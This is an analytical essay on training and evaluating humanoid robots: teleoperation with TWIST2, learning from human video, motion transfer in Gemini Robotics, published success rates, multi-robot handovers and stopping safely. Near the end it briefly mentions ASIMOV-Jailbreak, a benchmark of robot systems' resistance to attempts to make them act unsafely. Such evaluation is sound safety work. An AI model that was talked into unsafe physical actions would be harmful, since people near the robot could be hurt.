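A VLA does best at movements like those in its training examples, so the examples for a whole-body task have to include stepping, bending and gripping within the same few seconds. *TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao et al., 2025) argues that good systems for recording examples at scale already exist for two-armed robots but not for humanoids. Developers have tried to close this gap with better teleoperation, video of people, recordings from other robots and practice in simulation.

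### Why whole-body examples are scarce

To record an example on ALOHA 2, an operator moves a pair of smaller arms by hand, and the robot's arms copy them while its base stays still. If the operator makes a mistake, the robot drops something or bumps the table, and the operator can try again within seconds.

A humanoid gives the operator much more to control. The Unitree G1 that Ze's team used has 29 joints in its body, 14 in its hands and two in an added neck. On Apollo 2, a pair of SharpaWave hands alone has 44 degrees of freedom. Some earlier systems split the job between two people, one for the arms and one for the legs. They had to coordinate movements that a single person makes without thinking, such as leaning back while lifting. In other systems, one person could control the whole robot but needed a second person to start and stop it.

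A mistake can also make the robot fall. Someone then has to pick it up and check it for damage, and the recording is probably useless. An operator worried about falls may move the robot slowly and avoid deep bends, and a policy trained on those recordings will move the same way.

Under remote control, the G1 could fold only three towels in a row. Ze and colleagues attribute this limit to its motors overheating.

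Whole-body tasks also need more varied examples. Suppose a tabletop policy needs examples with an object in 20 different positions. If the robot can also stop in 10 places and work at three body heights, the same coverage takes 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 combinations. No team records them all, so the VLA has to generalize across much larger gaps between its examples.

### How one person steers the whole robot

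TWIST2 lets one operator control a humanoid by moving naturally. The operator wears a virtual reality headset and a tracker on each lower leg, and holds a controller in each hand. The headset and trackers cost about $1,000 and take about a minute to set up. The robot's motorised neck costs $250 and its stereo camera $400.

The system estimates the operator's posture up to 100 times a second. A program then has to convert it for a robot with different proportions, which it does by choosing the joint angles that minimise

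Σ wᵢ × (rotation errorᵢ)² + λ × Σ wₖ × (position errorₖ)²

The first sum compares the orientation of each part of the robot's body with that of the same part of the operator's body. The second compares positions relative to the pelvis, for the lower body only. Foot positions matter because feet slide if they don't land in the right place. Leaving out arm positions makes the arms less sensitive to the headset's errors in estimating where the operator is. The weights wᵢ, wₖ and λ set how much each error counts.

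A whole-body controller trained in simulation turns the result into balanced movement 50 times a second, so the operator doesn't have to control each joint to keep the robot upright. The total delay is under 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds in the team's previous system. At a walking speed of 0.3 metres per second, the robot moves 15 centimetres in 0.5 seconds but only 3 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so the shorter delay helps the operator stop it within reach of a shelf.

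The computer stores the camera images along with the commands sent to the controller. These pairs are the training examples for a policy that sends the same kind of commands to the same controller. The policy therefore replaces the operator without having to learn balance from the recordings.

An expert operator took 18.5 minutes to record 98 examples of picking up and placing objects with both hands, and 19.5 minutes to record 46 that also involved moving around. All of them succeeded. Adding movement cut the rate from about 320 examples an hour to about 140. These were simple jobs, and a skilled operator would record examples of emptying bins far more slowly. Still, the rate fell by little more than half, which suggests that recording time is only part of the reason for the shortage. Teams also need enough working humanoids, trained operators and different rooms.

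The operator's view of the scene made a large difference. Ze's team asked a novice and an expert to collect 10 examples with the full system and with parts of it removed.

| Setup | Novice: successes, time | Expert: successes, time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 12, 76 s | 10 of 11, 60 s |
| No depth in the image | 10 of 12, 91 s | 10 of 15, 106 s |
| No moving neck | 7 of 17, 144 s | 9 of 12, 81 s |
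| Operator looks at the robot directly | 10 of 13, 94 s | 10 of 10, 43 s |

The operators tended to close the hand above the object when they had no depth perception, and they could not look around without the neck. The novice used the full system first and had gained practice by the time the team removed features, so the test probably understates how much the neck helps beginners. The expert was fastest when looking directly at the robot, but only because they stood next to it, which is impractical when a robot walks through a building. With only two people in the study, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

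TWIST2 records much less detail for the fingers than for the legs. The G1's hands have three fingers each, and the team treats them as simple grippers. The operator presses a button, and the system sets the finger joints to

q = (1 − α) × q_open + α × q_closed

where α runs from 0 for an open hand to 1 for a closed one. A single number is enough to pick up a basket. It cannot describe how 22 separate axes should move to tie a knot, so a team training Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands would need to track the operator's fingers as well, while the same person walks and bends.

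The team also removes failed attempts before training. This keeps the policy from copying mistakes, but it discards examples of recovering from them. Boston Dynamics had to record such recoveries deliberately before Atlas could deal with dropped parts.

Ze and colleagues trained policies on two tasks. After 50 examples, the G1 kicked a box to a target in 6 of 7 trials, although it could only kick straight ahead. After 170 examples of picking a cup off a shelf and putting it in a box on the floor, the robot usually reached the cup, but a slight drift of the hand often spoiled the grasp. A few hours of whole-body recording can therefore produce a usable but narrow skill.

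### Learning from video of people

A policy a = π(o, l) learns from observations o and instructions l paired with movements a. Filming people as they carry, sweep and tidy every day requires no robot. The video supplies o, and someone can add l, but it contains no robot movement a. It also doesn't record how hard a person grips or how much an object weighs.

Luo's team used recorded human motion to train the SONIC balance controller. Jiang's team trained networks to recognise movements in video before training a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Figure attributes most of Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes to pretraining on recordings of people.

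A more direct method is to copy one demonstration and correct it through practice. 何 (2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, describes how Google DeepMind researchers taught Apollo 2 to play cornhole, a game in which players throw beanbags at a hole in a sloping board. They used Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose AI model that Google opened to developers on 13 October 2026. The process had four steps:

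1. Argon analysed a video of people playing, tracked the arm swing and the release, and matched them to the robot's joints and hand.
2. It measured the board's position with the robot's cameras and built a physics simulation of the board and the robot.
3. It practised in the simulation, adjusting the posture and swing until the arm moved in a smooth arc.
4. On the real robot, it used the result of each throw to shift the release point by a few centimetres.

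Apollo 2 then put seven bags in a row through the hole. According to 何, the method takes hours, while building such a simulation by hand takes weeks. The method saves engineering time, but this comparison does not show that it is faster than recording an operator.

The last step was necessary because small errors in a simulation become large ones in a throw. If a bag lands at the height from which it left the hand, and air resistance is negligible, its range is

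R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the release speed and θ the angle. Since v is squared, a 2% error in speed changes the range by about 4%, or 20 centimetres in a 5-metre throw. The standard hole is only about 15 centimetres across.

Simulation errors are also unusually easy to correct in cornhole. The board stays still, every throw gives a clear result, and an error affects each throw in roughly the same way, so one adjustment can cancel it. When a robot picks up bins of different weights, the error changes each time. A player can also throw a beanbag without taking a step, so the cornhole result is better evidence about arm control than about walking.

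### Motion transfer between robot bodies

Ze and colleagues suggest that researchers standardise on one humanoid before they scale up data collection, because recordings from one robot are hard to reuse on another. Google DeepMind has instead tried to make recordings reusable across robots with motion transfer, a method presented in the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5*.

The robots share one VLA, which does not need to be specialised for each body. Parada reported in September 2025 that tasks recorded only on ALOHA 2 also worked on the original Apollo and on a two-armed Franka robot, "and vice versa", so skills recorded on Apollo also transferred to other robots.

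Suppose the only recordings of opening a drawer come from ALOHA 2, while Apollo's recordings are all of packing fruit. The network can learn from the ALOHA 2 recordings what a drawer handle looks like, where to grip it and which way to pull, and from the Apollo recordings which commands move Apollo's arm to a given place. To open a drawer with Apollo, it has to combine the two, though no recording shows them together. This works only if the network learns the movement partly as motion of the hand relative to the drawer, because ALOHA 2's joint angles would put Apollo's hand somewhere else.

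Measuring the benefit of motion transfer requires three versions of the model: one trained only on Apollo's recordings, one trained on recordings from all the robots, and one trained on all the recordings with motion transfer. The difference in performance between the first two shows the effect of the additional data, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of motion transfer. The drawer task would also have to be excluded from Apollo's recordings in all three versions, or the test would partly measure practice of that task on Apollo itself.

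Parada's announcement gives examples of transfer but no success rates, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from DeepMind's method and how much from training on many robots. Training on many robots may account for a good part of it, since the VLA that Hu and colleagues used did far better on humanoid tasks after training on other robots, without DeepMind's method.

The 1.5 results also cover only arms. ALOHA 2 has no legs, so Apollo cannot learn from its recordings how far from a drawer to stand or when to lean back as the drawer opens. A humanoid can probably reuse what the network has learned about handles and grips, but it has to learn steps and posture from humanoid recordings, human movement or simulation. In July 2026, Parada did not explain where version 2's examples of walking came from.

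She did say that one of the July models, On-Device 2, inherited motion transfer from version 1.5. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 very likely uses it too, since the same checkpoint reportedly controls both Apollo 2 and the legless Franka Duo. Google DeepMind probably kept the method in version 2.5, which followed less than four months later.

### Adapting to a new robot

Motion transfer should also reduce the number of examples a new robot needs, because the network can already perform many tasks and mainly has to learn how the new body moves. Parada reported that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind demonstrated this adaptation on Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots, which differ in shape, sensors and degrees of freedom. Recording 200 examples in three hours would allow 54 seconds for each, which is realistic for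 tabletop work.

This result concerns arms, not walking. A new pair of arms can do a task badly at first without falling over, but a new humanoid first needs a controller suited to its weight, motors and feet to stay upright. Developers usually train this controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. The VLA then has to learn how the new robot steps and stops. At TWIST2's rate for mobile tasks, an operator could record 200 simple examples in about 85 minutes, but making the robot balance would take separate work.

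The number of examples needed also depends on what the robot has to do afterwards. Two hundred examples of packing a box may be enough for a new arm to pack boxes, and perhaps to do other tasks the network has learned on other robots, but are unlikely to be enough for every task those robots can do. Parada says that adapting "typically" takes fewer than 200 examples but doesn't give success rates for each robot, so it is unclear how well the robots performed after adapting.

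In November 2026, Google DeepMind still promised on its page for the 2.5 family that the models could be adapted to "any bi-arm robot" in a few hours. The company also said there that the models scale from arms to complex humanoid bodies, but it gave no adaptation time for a robot with legs.

### Practising in a simulated copy

InfoQ lists faster learning among the improvements in Gemini Robotics 2.5, and Gemini 4 Argon may be one reason. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published on 13 October, four weeks before the release of 2.5, describes ways to use Argon to train and control robots. The two projects share at least one contributor, since Google DeepMind also credits Rao for Gemini Robotics 2. But in Rao's examples Argon controls the robots itself, so they demonstrate the methods but don't show how much those methods contributed to 2.5.

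In one example, Google again used the four-legged Spot, with an arm on its back. The task was to find two drinks cans and throw them away in a pedal bin. Argon had the robot pick up a can and inspect it with its wrist camera. Argon then built a copy of the bin, with a working pedal, in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where it practised balancing on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth. The real robot stepped on the real pedal only after this practice.

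Rao instructed Argon to check the robot's position before each risky action. Argon had to confirm with the front cameras that the foot was over the centre of the pedal. It also had to run two further AI agents, one to check the foot and the other to check that the hand was above the open bin.

Simulated practice is useful here because a simulated Spot can fall a thousand times without damage while the program searches for a stable stance. Simulation also predicts geometry quite reliably, such as whether the arm can reach the bin while one foot is on the pedal. The result carries over only partly to a humanoid, because Spot keeps three feet on the floor when it presses the pedal and a humanoid keeps only one.

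The simulation is most likely to be inaccurate about contact. Images show the shape of a pedal but not how stiff its spring is, how much a closed bin weighs or how slippery the bin's sides are. Rao writes that Argon can build simulations from robot cameras, first-person video and even sketches on paper. With a sketch, the program has to estimate nearly all the forces.

Suppose a robot lifts a 5-kilogram bin by pressing a hand against each side. To stop it slipping, each hand has to press with at least

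N = mg / (2μ)

where m is the bin's mass and μ the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.8 in the simulation, about 31 newtons is enough, and a policy might learn to press with 35. If the real bin is smooth plastic with μ = 0.4, each hand needs 61 newtons and the bin slides out. The camera checks would not prevent this, because the hands are in the right place.

Practice can make such errors worse. The program keeps the movements that score best, and some may score well because of a flaw in the simulation, such as a foot that grips the floor better than a real one could. Varying the physics between attempts, as Zhang's team did when training FALCON, reduces this risk, although the resulting movement may be more cautious than necessary.

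Argon can also practise in generated video. In another of Rao's examples, it directed a pair of robot hands in the video-generation model Gemini Omni to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word ARGON. Over 33 steps, it wrote a short instruction, inspected the resulting frames and revised the next instruction. The prompt required it to state which areas became empty after a tile moved, since Omni may otherwise leave a copy of the tile behind. Duplicated objects would be a serious flaw in a practice environment, and one that physics simulators don't have, although their friction can be wrong.

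### Learning from failed attempts

Failed attempts can be useful if someone works out what went wrong. Engineers normally do this by watching the recordings, which is slow when a robot produces hundreds. Rao lists several ways Argon can help, including describing recordings, estimating progress and making repeated improvements on real robots. These steps can be repeated in a loop.

The robot attempts the task while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. The model then labels the footage with what actually happened. For example, if the robot tries to put a can in a bin but the can ends up on the floor, the recording is a bad example of using the bin. Relabelling it as an example of putting a can on the floor can make some of the data usable.

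Next, the model estimates how close the robot was to success at each moment. If the estimate rises as the hand approaches the can and drops sharply two seconds later, the problem probably began around the time of that drop. The model can then propose a change, such as stopping closer to the table or closing the hand later. The robot tries the change in simulation or in reality, and the team keeps it if the success rate improves.

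The diagnosis can be wrong because the visible failure in a whole-body task often comes well after its cause. For example, a can may slip during the walk because the robot stopped too far from it and gripped it with its fingertips. A model that considers only the slip might propose a tighter grip, which wouldn't correct where the robot stopped and could crush the can. Cameras also don't measure forces, so a weak motor and a slippery floor can look much the same.

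Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about physical and spatial reasoning. Rao reports that this is the best result of any leading model. The score suggests that Argon can interpret a scene well, but finding the cause of a fall is harder than answering questions about a scene, and ERQA does not measure how often a proposed fix works on a robot.

Trials on a real humanoid are slow, so teams run few of them, and chance can also make a useless fix look like an improvement. A robot that normally succeeds 60% of the time will succeed in at least 8 of 10 trials about 17% of the time, even if the fix does nothing. If the model proposes five useless fixes and the team tests each 10 times, there is a 60% chance that at least one reaches that score. A model that generates ideas quickly makes this problem worse unless the team retests the winning change in new trials.

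## What the tests and demonstrations show

Google DeepMind's own results should be read with some care because a small number of trials can mislead. In July 2026, the company published 11 success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, ranging from 32% to 92%. Eight test hands or grippers, and only three cover tasks that also involve the legs and torso. The main results for version 2.5 are a 96% success rate in car plants and a range of improvements over an earlier model. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either set of results involved walking.

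### Hands and grippers

humanoid.guide lists the eight hand and gripper results for version 2.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
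| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Kit various tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

Apollo 2 was far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, although it used the same hands for both. Much of the difference is probably because the socket's thread keeps the bulb straight while the robot unscrews it, so even a poor grip can work. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to hold it straight until the thread catches, and a slight tilt can jam it.

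Bags are also difficult because they change shape whenever the fingers touch them, so the robot has to keep adjusting its grip. To seal a ziplock bag, it has to press hard along a narrow strip that its own fingers partly hide from the cameras.

The five SharpaWave success rates are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 trials per task. With 25 trials, the robot would have tied the trash bag 11 times, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The order of the four weaker tasks therefore means little, but the gap between them and the 92% for unscrewing a bulb is too wide to be chance.

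The two robots did different tasks, so the Franka Duo's higher scores don't prove that grippers work better than five-fingered hands. A gripper might be no better at tying a bag. But Google DeepMind did say that using several fingers to manipulate objects was challenging when it published the figures. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at the company, said in July that true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web. He added that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

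On-Device 2, the smaller July model, succeeded more often with more training. Google DeepMind's model card gives its success rates on the SO101 and the Dexmate, two-armed robots that the model had been newly adapted to control. As training hours per task increased, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous On-Device model reached only 6.7% and 33.3%, so the improvement is large, but the SO101 still failed almost half the time at its best.

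### How much version 2.5 improved

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real-world tasks in its laboratories. According to 凤凰网, success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the tasks covered tool use, flexible objects and precise work.

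Neither 凤凰网, which refers to an earlier baseline, nor Gasgoo, which refers to "previous models", names the model Google DeepMind used for comparison. If it was version 2, the team made these gains in less than four months, but if it was an older model, the gains include improvements already present in version 2 by July.

The percentages are almost certainly relative, so a rise of 100% would mean that the success rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. If they were percentage points, a rise of 100 would mean that the old model always failed at some type of task and the new one always succeeded.

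Relative gains also limit how good the old model can have been. If its success rate was b and the gain was g, the new rate is b × (1 + g), which cannot exceed 100%. The old rate therefore cannot have been higher than

b = 1 / (1 + g)

The old model succeeded at most 77% of the time on any type of task, since each type improved by at least 30%, and at most 50% of the time on the type that improved most, by 100%.

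In July, version 2 had already scored above 77% on two of the three gripper tests and on unscrewing a bulb. Either the November tests included harder tasks than these, or the baseline was an older model.

Relative gains can also make a small improvement look large. A robot whose success rate rises from 5% to 10% has improved by 100%, but it still fails 90% of the time. Going from 70% to 91% is only a 30% improvement, but it cuts failures from 30 to 9 in every 100 attempts, which is worth much more to a factory.

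If the baseline was version 2 and the gains applied to the July hand tasks, the success rate would be between 57% and 88% for tying a trash bag and between 42% and 64% for the dustpan task. These are calculations, not test results, but even if the success rate doubled, Apollo 2 would still fail more than a third of its dustpan attempts. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's claim of "human-level dexterity".

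At 20% to 30% higher speed, a task that took 60 seconds takes 46 to 50. Combined with the higher success rate, this means a robot could complete about 1.6 (1.2 × 1.3) to 2.6 (1.3 × 2) times as many tasks an hour, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. A robot that used to complete 30 tasks an hour would complete between 47 and 78.

The tasks that news reports name all rely on the hands, so these gains say very little about walking.

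### Kitting at Mercedes-Benz

The trial at Mercedes-Benz is the best evidence that version 2.5 works outside a laboratory. Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik had worked together for more than two years before it. Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the plan was for Apollo to bring parts to workers on the production line and to inspect components. Bringing parts to the line would be a whole-body task if the robot walked there. heise online's *Humanoid robots* reports that after about a year of trials in Kecskemét and Berlin, Mercedes-Benz agreed to invest a sum in the low tens of millions in Apptronik. The carmaker therefore has a financial interest in Apollo's success.

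The 2026 trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 kitted metal brackets autonomously with a 96% success rate, but the project is still a proof of concept. 凤凰网 points out that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving.

The robot probably stood still for most or all of the work, since the published accounts mention no walking. It might not have needed legs, because NASA says the earlier Apollo could also work as a mounted torso.

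The 96% success rate is a far better result if each attempt was a whole container of 20 brackets rather than a single bracket, but the accounts don't specify what counted as an attempt. If it was a single bracket and the errors are independent, Apollo 2 would place 20 in a row without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). If it was a whole container, the robot handled about 99.8% of the individual brackets correctly.

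The type of error matters too. If the robot drops a bracket and picks up another, the line loses a few seconds, but a wrong bracket in the container could reach a worker, who would have to stop and find the right one. Version 2's 78.9% for kitting tools is not a fair comparison because it comes from a different robot handling more varied objects.

### Walking and using the hands together

The only published success rates for whole-body tasks come from version 2 running on Apollo 2 with the Inspire hands. According to humanoid.guide, the robot picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of trials, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%.

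These percentages would fit 29 successes out of 38, 26 out of 38 and 16 out of 35. With so few trials, the gap between the shelf and the table could easily be chance, but the gap between the shelf and the floor probably isn't. Google DeepMind described the whole-body and gripper results together as medium to high. That description is generous, because the robot failed more than half its attempts to pick something up off the floor.

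If each attempt to pick up an object from the floor has an independent 45.7% chance of success, allowing three attempts raises the chance to 84%. A robot that had to pick up five objects, with up to three attempts at each, would still get all five only 42% of the time. The attempts may not be independent, however, because a robot standing in the wrong place may fail the same way again.

The accounts also don't specify whether Apollo 2 walked to the objects or started within reach of them. If it started within reach, even these tests measured only bending and grasping, without walking.

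Longer jobs also depend on the planner. Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 scored 60.0% when it directed a VLA on a real robot, up from 48.6% for ER 1.6. ER 2 scored 42.9% with a simulated robot and 74.0% when a person carried out its instructions by remote control. The VLA therefore seems to cause some, but not all, of the failures. The figures do not show that the real robot was a humanoid.

The other evidence is video. AInauten's *Google DeepMind’s new AI model can control a robot’s entire body* describes Apollo 2 taking specific items off a shelf, and Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* describes the robot tidying shelves with hands made by Sharpa. The table lists the whole-body demonstrations and claims, each with the most closely related success rate.

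| Demonstration or claim | Version | Closest published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a watering can from a table to a low shelf | 2 | None for the whole task |
| Take specific items off a shelf | 2 | 76.3% for picking up from a shelf |
| Tidy shelves | 2 | None for the whole task |
| Clean up trash | 2 | 44% for tying a trash bag |
| Empty a bin | Unclear | None |
| Sweep a floor | Unclear | 32% for using a dustpan, with version 2 |
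| Step, squat and bend in cluttered spaces | 2.5 | None |

Parada's July announcement and the press accounts give no duration or playback speed for any of these. A video also shows only that the robot succeeded at least once. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, a team that films 10 attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success.

According to Slashdot, Google DeepMind trained version 2 for the skills shown in the July videos, using teleoperation, video examples and simulations. Slashdot adds that AI models cannot yet do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. Google DeepMind, however, says that version 2 can complete tasks it has not been trained on. Both claims could be true if the new tasks are similar to the ones it was trained on.

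The published results for both versions leave out how often Apollo 2 falls, how far it walks before grasping, how much its load weighs and how often a person has to intervene. Version 2.5 has no published success rate for any whole-body task, so it is unclear whether Apollo 2 has become better at picking things up off the floor since July.

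## Working with people and with other robots

In a July 2026 demonstration, Google DeepMind had the humanoid Apollo 2 work beside the two-armed Franka F3 Duo. Apollo 2 can fetch things from across a room, while the Franka, which has no legs, stays at its bench and does precise work with its grippers. To share a job, the robots need a way to divide the steps and pass objects to each other. To work near people, they also need to be able to stop safely, which is hard for a robot that balances on two legs.

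### How Apollo 2 and the Franka share a job

ER 2 assigns the steps. Google says different machines communicate through "a shared semantic understanding" when they hand work over. This probably means the messages describe objects and steps, such as "the parts are in the tote", rather than joint angles.

Google's launch posts don't make clear whether one ER model directs both robots or each robot has its own. A single copy of ER 2 would have one function for each robot, and would call Apollo 2's to fetch something and the Franka's to pack something. Separate copies would exchange messages. This would make it easier to add robots, but the two planners could disagree. One might record a part as delivered while the other robot is still holding it, or each might wait for the other to move first.

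Parada wrote that the robots communicate and work together, which sounds more like two planners than one. But one planner would be simpler to build with ER 2's function calls, and a company might still describe the result as robots communicating. *Gemini Robotics*, Google DeepMind's product page as of August 2026, adds only that two robots can divide the work of a single task.

A good planner would give each step to the robot that does it better. If Apollo 2 had to pick a part from a shelf and the Franka had to insert it precisely, then at July's success rates the pair would finish the job about 68% of the time (0.763 × 0.896), provided the handover never failed. If the handover worked nine times in ten, that would fall to about 62%. IT Brief UK similarly says that dividing the labour between robots helps only if the software manages communication and task allocation reliably.

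Timing a handover is easy if Apollo 2 puts the object down, because the Franka can wait until the humanoid's hand is out of the way. A one-second error then only delays the handover by a second. Google DeepMind's picture of the demonstration shows the two robots at a workbench with a grey tote, a setup that would suit this kind of handover.

Passing an object from hand to hand is harder because both robots have to hold it for a moment. If Apollo 2 lets go too early, the object falls, and if it lets go too late, the robots pull against each other. A 20-newton tug at a hand one metre above the floor shifts the point where a 70-kilogram robot needs support from the floor by about 3 centimetres. Letting go also removes the weight the robot was leaning back to balance. ER 2's average timing error of about a second is far too large to time the release, so the VLA or a force sensor in the hand would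 have to control it.

Neither launch post describes what happens if one robot fails. ER 2 can have a robot repeat a step, so a dropped part need not end the job. If the retry fails too, the planner could give the step to the other robot, but only if that robot can reach the object. Apollo 2 could walk to the bench and take over from a broken Franka, probably with less precision, but the Franka can't fetch anything if Apollo 2 falls. With a single planner, a lost connection would leave both robots without their next step.

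### Spoken corrections and requests for help

Version 2 takes spoken corrections and can explain its approach while it acts. A correction passes through several programs before it changes the movement. Suppose a person takes two seconds to say "not that bin, the blue one", ER 2 takes half a second to respond, and the VLA needs another half second to replace the movement it has already planned. A robot walking at 0.3 metres per second covers 90 centimetres in that time. This delay is acceptable for changing bins but too long for a spoken "stop" to replace an emergency stop.

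The product page calls this ability ideal for instructing robots in "volatile, hazardous environments". This claim is hard to reconcile with the ER 2 model card, in which Google DeepMind rules out safety-critical use.

Sometimes the robot should start the conversation. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that a robot should ask when an instruction is unclear, because a wrong guess about what someone wants can cause physical harm. But constant questions would make the robot useless. A simple rule is to ask when

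(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the robot has understood correctly, L is the cost of a mistake and c is the cost of interrupting someone. If a question takes 10 seconds of a person's time and a mistake takes five minutes to fix, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 30. If a mistake could drop a heavy part on someone's foot, it should ask much sooner. The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate, and an overconfident model will ask too rarely.

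Google DeepMind introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test this kind of judgement. It measures how safely an ER model directs a VLA, including whether the ER model:

- enforces safety limits and refuses function calls that would break them
- monitors the surroundings for new dangers
- predicts whether the robot is physically able to do the task
- requests human help when it is uncertain.

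Suppose someone tells Apollo 2 to put a full crate on a high shelf. If the crate is over the permitted weight, ER 2 should refuse to call the VLA. If the shelf is out of reach, ER 2 should recognise this before the robot lifts anything. If there are two crates, it should ask which one to move. A fair test also needs ordinary requests that the model should carry out, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The July launch posts give no scores on ASIMOV-Agentic.

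*ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, an earlier benchmark in the same series, uses generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether models detect the risk, reason about it and trigger an intervention. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example with the 1.5 models. Given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, the system identified the risk of electric shock and put the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

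ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google DeepMind released as open source on 10 November 2026, tests how well robot systems resist attempts to make them act unsafely, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### Halting when someone comes close

Google reports that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. ER 2 does this by calling a safety function, just as it calls the VLA. The table gives Google DeepMind's results for ER 2, its predecessor and two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

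| Test | ER 1.6 | Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Human proximity, at 1 metre | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

The instruction test measures whether a model respects physical limits, such as a ban on lifting heavy objects, when it reasons about a task. ER 2 more than doubled its predecessor's score, but most of that gain only brought it level with general-purpose models. It leads Opus 5 by two percentage points.

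ER 2 has a clearer lead in detecting people. If half the test scenes had someone within a metre, ER 1.6's score of 51.1% would be about as accurate as guessing. ER 2 was still wrong in 7% of cases, and the score doesn't separate missed people from false alarms. A false alarm stops work for a few seconds, but the robot could hit a person it misses. It could also hit someone when it resumes work, because it may treat the area as clear after losing sight of them behind a shelf.

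Speed matters as well as accuracy. The distance at which a robot has to detect an approaching person is roughly

D = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + s

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time to detect the person and respond, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and s is how far it travels while stopping. Google's streaming service for developers accepts only one image per second, so a person could walk into view up to a second before the next image. If ER 2 then needs half a second to respond, t_r is 1.5 seconds. If the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, and the robot walks at 0.3 metres per second and takes a second to stop, D is about 4.1 metres, so detecting people at 1 metre would be much too late.

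Google DeepMind may use a faster connection on its own robots, but a factory would still want a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, that stops the robot without waiting for a language model. In January 2026, the company's page on responsible robotics described human detection in the 1.5 models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A safety-rated function is one that engineers have shown to fail very rarely. The usual limit for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, a very different standard from 93% accuracy on a benchmark.

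The same page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. ER 2's judgement is one slice, and physical and operational safeguards are others. The developer remains responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. Google also requires developers to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people come near the robot, because its cameras and microphones record them.

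### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

*Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, a set of unsigned engineering notes, describes three ways to stop a machine, as defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest but keeps the power on, so the machine can hold its position and resume later.

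All three stop categories can be safe for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes hold the joints when the power is off. A category 0 stop makes a standing humanoid fall. Category 1 only delays the fall unless the robot sits, kneels or leans on something before the power is cut. Category 2 is the natural choice when someone walks past, since the robot can stay upright and carry on afterwards. But it relies on the motors, the sensors and the balance controller, so it doesn't help if one of those has failed.

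Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a fall after a power cut may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a 1.73-metre robot, the height of the original Apollo, toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. The falling robot could hit someone standing 1 metre away, the distance in the proximity test. A robot with limp joints would crumple instead, making its fall shorter but harder to predict.

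Anything the robot is carrying would fall too. With the power off, the arms sag and the hands may lose their grip. A 25-kilogram load, the original Apollo's maximum, gains about 245 joules falling 1 metre, as much as a 5-kilogram weight gains falling 5 metres.

Having four legs reduces the risk of an emergency stop but does not remove it. In its manual for the four-legged RBQ, the Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics warns that the emergency button cuts power to every motor and that the legs do not lock automatically. The robot can still slide on a slope or a slippery floor. The company reserves the button for real emergencies because repeated use can make the robot lose stability.

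A walking humanoid also has to finish its step before it can stop. It must place a foot at the capture point, which is about 9 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass when it walks at 0.3 metres per second and 15 centimetres ahead at 0.5. If the command to stop arrives just after a foot has landed elsewhere, the robot needs another step.

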